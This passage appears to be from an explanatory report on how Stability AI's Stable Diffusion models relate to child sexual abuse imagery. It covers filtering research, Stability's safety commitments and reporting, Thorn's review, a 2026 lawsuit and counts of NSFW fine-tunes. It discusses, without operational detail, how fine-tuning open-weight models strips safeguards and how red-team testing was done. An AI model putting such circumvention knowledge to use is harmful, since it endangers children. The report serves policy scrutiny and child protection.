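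They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best detected about 94 percent of them but wrongly flagged 35 percent of the test pictures without children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, missing 6 percent of those that show children would leave millions of them in the dataset.

The researchers then trained models from scratch with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design, using two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, which also requires the model to combine a child with a second concept. Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the person looked.

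Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in four, for example, that chance reaches 97 percent after 12 attempts. A filter that lowers r therefore helps much only if it makes the number of attempts needed very large.

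*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that after filtering, a user needed at most 12 attempts to be very likely to get a child wearing glasses, up to about ten more than without filtering. The people in the pictures also looked at least six years older on average. Fine-tuning on pictures of children removed most of that age difference and brought the number of attempts back to roughly the unfiltered level.

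Filtering also changed images unrelated to misuse. The filtered models generated older women when prompted for a "mother", and one of the models was worse at generating playgrounds.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in has limits. Their pictures showed faces, and any visible bodies were clothed. A model's ability to produce CSAM may differ from its ability to add glasses. Their models were also much smaller in scale than Stable Diffusion. The researchers expect filtering to be less effective on a larger dataset, because more pictures of children would slip through.

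A better detector would not solve the problem for models with open weights. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character it could not have seen, because the character first appeared after the model was trained. They could not produce the character by prompting, but after they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 results showed the character wearing glasses. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it releases them. They did not test removing explicit images, as Stability did for version 2.0, but they cited earlier research in which the 2.x models still produced sexually explicit content.

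## Stability's commitments, its own reporting and the lawsuit, 2024 to 2026

On 23 April 2024, four months after the Stanford study, Stability AI and eight other companies adopted Safety by Design, a set of child-safety principles for generative AI. Thorn had drawn them up with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the other signatories, and says Stability AI and other companies helped write the accompanying paper of recommended measures. All nine companies agreed to publish progress updates, and Stability AI said it would do so every year from 2025.

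### The promises

Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* groups the company's specific promises under three heads: develop, deploy and maintain.

Under "develop", Stability promised to avoid training data with a known risk of containing CSAM, and to remove and report any CSAM it found. It said it would keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two. It also promised to red-team its models and to include a record of AI origin "by default in any image or video that our models output".

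Under "deploy", Stability promised to check what users submit and what they get back, to give them a way to report abuse, and to assess models before hosting them, with help from police where possible. It would release models with unknown risks in phases. Each model card would have a section on child safety.

Under "maintain", Stability promised to keep removing and reporting CSAM on its platforms and to use the AI label in its reports to NCMEC. It also promised to use publicly available information to learn how offenders were abusing its models.

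The general principle on marking commits Stability only to "considering" watermarks and similar techniques where technically feasible, which is much weaker than the specific promise of marking by default. Stability also did not promise to withdraw any base model already in circulation. That omission matters because fine-tuning can undo later precautions, and offenders already had version 1.5.

In July 2024 Stability announced a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation to combat AI-generated abuse imagery. It also joined Pathways, a programme in which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises companies on child safety. Stability later added the foundation's list of known CSAM to its training data checks.

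### Stability's figures for the first year

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* covers April 2024 to April 2025, and the company posted the main figures on its website. It reported that it had detected no CSAM in training data, tested every model, and found no CSAM-related problem in any of them. Each of these results is narrower than it first appears.

Stability compared "a subset" of the training data it was then using with lists of known CSAM from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation. The post does not give the size of the subset. Even a check of all the data would have missed CSAM that was not on the lists, and it would not have shown what was in the data used to train the 2022 models. Stability also used classifiers to filter out sexual content. If the classifiers worked well, the training data would have contained little adult sexual content alongside its pictures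 of children. But the post has no figures on how much they missed, and it does not describe a separate step for pictures of children.

Since trying to generate CSAM can be a crime, Stability mostly used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a proxy. This is sensible, because a model that cannot produce nudity at all is unlikely to produce CSAM. But the result is harder to interpret, because Stability does not explain what counted as a "CSAM related" problem when the prompts concerned adults. Stability also fine-tunes a model again if testing reveals a harmful capability, so the zero result may describe models after that further fine-tuning.

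A British police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, worked with Stability to red team Stable Diffusion 3 before its release, and Stability reports that the testers could not generate any CSAM. This is the best evidence in the report, because the test involved outsiders and apparently addressed CSAM itself. However, it covered only one model, and Stability does not say how many attempts the testers made or whether they tried fine-tuning the model first.

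That omission matters for open weights because, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, testing a model only with prompts does not capture what people can do once they have modified it. They read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found no mention of tests after fine-tuning. Two of the models were Stability's, Stable Video Diffusion from 2023 and Stable Virtual Camera from 2025. For both, the researchers found licence terms against non-consensual intimate imagery but nothing about filtering sexual content from the training data or testing for it. They wrote to the developers of all ten models, and only one replied, which was not Stability. Stability may have done tests that it did not publish, and the 2023 model predates its commitments, but outsiders have little evidence with which to check its claim that it tested everything.

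### Marking and reporting

Stability's own account shows that it had not kept its promise to mark outputs by default. Images and videos from its hosted service carry signed metadata that identifies the model and version, under an industry standard called C2PA. Its openly released models do not add this metadata, and the company acknowledged that this needed "further work". It had also tried other kinds of watermark and found that they made the pictures worse.

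Marking would help investigators recognise synthetic images, but it would be of limited use against a determined offender, who can strip metadata from a file and, with an open model, may be able to switch off the step that adds it. The promise was perhaps too ambitious for open models, but Stability did not exempt them from it.

During the year Stability sent 13 reports to NCMEC. These may concern fewer than 13 people, because the company can file several reports about one user, for example after repeated attempts to upload known CSAM. The number could be this low because Stability's safeguards deterred offenders, because its detection missed some of them, or because few tried the service. The last explanation fits the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that some offender forums ban members who try to use online services.

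Stability can count only what passes through systems it operates. On its hosted service, filters check prompts and images, software compares uploads with known CSAM, and moderators review a sample of the rest. None of this applies to downloaded models, so the thirteen reports give almost no indication of how much abuse imagery people produce with private copies. Neither does the absence of user reports of CSAM-related violations, since offenders are unlikely to report themselves and other people who see an image may not know which model produced it. Stability also promised to monitor publicly available information, which could have revealed something about private use, but its post contains no findings from such monitoring.

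### Thorn's review of October 2025

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reviewed the first year across all the participating companies. Together they had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed access to hundreds of models built to make child abuse imagery, and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports. Those reports included Stability's 13, and some covered material made without AI.

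The review relied partly on data from the companies that Thorn says it "did not independently verify", so it does not amount to an audit. Thorn also runs the initiative and supplies one of the detection tools Stability used, so it has some interest in the initiative's success. The review's criticisms are more useful than its totals because they go against that interest.

Thorn warns that filters for adult content can miss CSAM, including crudely produced material whose makers wanted to hide its origin, and recommends specialised tools and expert review. Stability had used specialised lists on only part of its data. For the rest, the post describes only classifiers for sexual content, which Thorn thinks are insufficient by themselves.

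Thorn also argues that companies should apply the same safeguards to open models as to closed ones, including cleaned training data, user reporting and documented misuse testing. It adds that they need to research protections that can survive deliberate tampering. Stability says it uses fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" to suppress harmful content before release. It reports no results on whether users can undo this by fine-tuning the released model themselves.

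Such protections may be possible. Kamachee and colleagues describe an experimental method that kept image models from relearning explicit content through up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning but still let them learn harmless subjects. They caution that people can partly get around most current methods of this type. A protection that adds a few hours of computing to an offender's work is worth having, but it would not stop the people who already train and trade abusive models.

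### The lawsuit

In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a person one of them knew had turned ordinary photographs of the girls, such as one taken at a school homecoming, into CSAM and traded some of it online. Local police arrested the suspect in December 2025. On 14 July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers amended the complaint to add two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI.

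The three original plaintiffs make the claims against Stability. The two who joined later, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, allege that relatives or acquaintances used xAI's chatbot, Grok.

It is still unclear how the Tennessee images connect to Stability. In March the lawyers wrote that the app on the suspect's phone had relied on Grok, and that police had identified xAI's tool to one girl's mother. The July version adds that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Both statements could be true, since an app can use more than one model, but the plaintiffs will need evidence of which model made which pictures.

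The quoted sentence does not include the model version, which also matters. If the app used 1.5, Stability can answer that Runway released it. If it used 2.0 or 2.1, the plaintiffs would be suing over the series they describe as safer. Their complaint about weakened safeguards would matter most if the app used SDXL (the next series) or a later model.

Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms acting for the plaintiffs, lists claims under Masha's Law, the Trafficking Victims Protection Act and state law. Masha's Law allows victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes to sue for damages, and the trafficking statute applies to those who knowingly benefit from a trafficking venture. The other claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and an order requiring better safeguards. They seek to represent two classes of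 people in the United States whose childhood images were made sexually explicit, one for images altered with Grok and the other for images altered with apps built on Stability's models.

The 2002 Supreme Court ruling that protects wholly virtual images probably won't help the defendants, because the pictures show real, identifiable girls. Federal law expressly covers pictures altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexual conduct, and the lawyers cite several appeals courts that have denied such pictures constitutional protection.

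The federal claims may be harder to prove against Stability than against xAI. In March the plaintiffs argued that xAI itself produced, held and distributed the images because Grok runs on its servers. Stability's open models can run on anyone's machines, and the company may never have received the images. The defective design and negligence claims seem to fit better, because they concern what Stability built and released.

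The plaintiffs allege that Stability released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that it had been trained on CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. The public evidence does not establish that Stability knew this. Before the August 2022 release, LAION's lead engineer had admitted that illegal images might remain in its data, and a Hugging Face engineer had warned Stability about misuse. But Stanford did not confirm CSAM in LAION-5B until December 2023. The plaintiffs' broader argument that abuse was foreseeable once a model could produce explicit images has better support, since Stability's own chief executive made much the same point in November 2022.

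Stability told NPR, whose report Michigan Public carried, that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had put "robust safeguards" in place. This general denial does not address the plaintiffs' most specific charge, that Stability strengthened its safeguards in version 2.0 and then removed them to win users back.

### Did Stability roll back its safeguards?

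Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told NPR that Stability "rolled those guardrails right back" to make its models popular again. Kamachee and colleagues provide the best public data on this claim. They counted the adapted models based on three generations of Stable Diffusion on the most popular site for sharing such models, and separated those tagged NSFW from the rest. They published the NSFW counts and the ratio of NSFW models to others. Dividing each count by its ratio gives the approximate number of other models.

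| Base model | NSFW-tagged models | Ratio of NSFW to other models | Other models (calculated) | NSFW share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

There are about 199 times fewer NSFW models for 2.x than for 1.x, mostly because people used 2.x so little for anything. The total number of adapted models is about 101 times lower, and the NSFW share is about half as large. If 2.x had kept the NSFW share of 1.x, there would have been around 370 NSFW models instead of 186.

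Halving the share is a real effect, but much smaller than the raw counts suggest. The filter's effect may have been larger if it also drove people away from 2.x. One user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said the community had abandoned the model because it could not generate NSFW content. But there were also about 81 times fewer models without an NSFW tag, and users had other complaints about 2.x. Once the makers of add-ons had stayed with 1.x, other people also had less reason to switch. The counts cannot separate these causes.

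Adapted models became popular again with SDXL, released in July 2023, and 41 percent of those based on it carried the NSFW tag, a higher share than for 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues infer from this that Stability appears to have stopped filtering out explicit images and gone back to training on them. They acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may also have contributed. SDXL produced better pictures at higher resolution, which would attract users in general, including people making explicit content, and they could fine-tune the base model to add what it lacked.

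Stability has documented relaxing its filter once, for version 2.1 in December 2022. That change supports the plaintiffs' account of the direction the company took after users complained. But people made very few NSFW models from either version 2.0 or 2.1. The large increase came with SDXL, and Stability has not disclosed how it filtered that model's training data. Its internal records could show how it did so, and the plaintiffs may be able to obtain them through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. The same records might show whether the company relaxed its filter for profit, which download patterns cannot establish.

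Even a proven rollback of the NSFW filter would be only indirect evidence about CSAM. Most NSFW content is legal and shows adults, and some of it is in a cartoon style. Kamachee and colleagues used NSFW content as a proxy for non-consensual sexual imagery in general because searching for the abusive material is legally and ethically risky. The proxy is even weaker for CSAM because offenders exchange their models on hidden forums, which are not included in a count from a public website.
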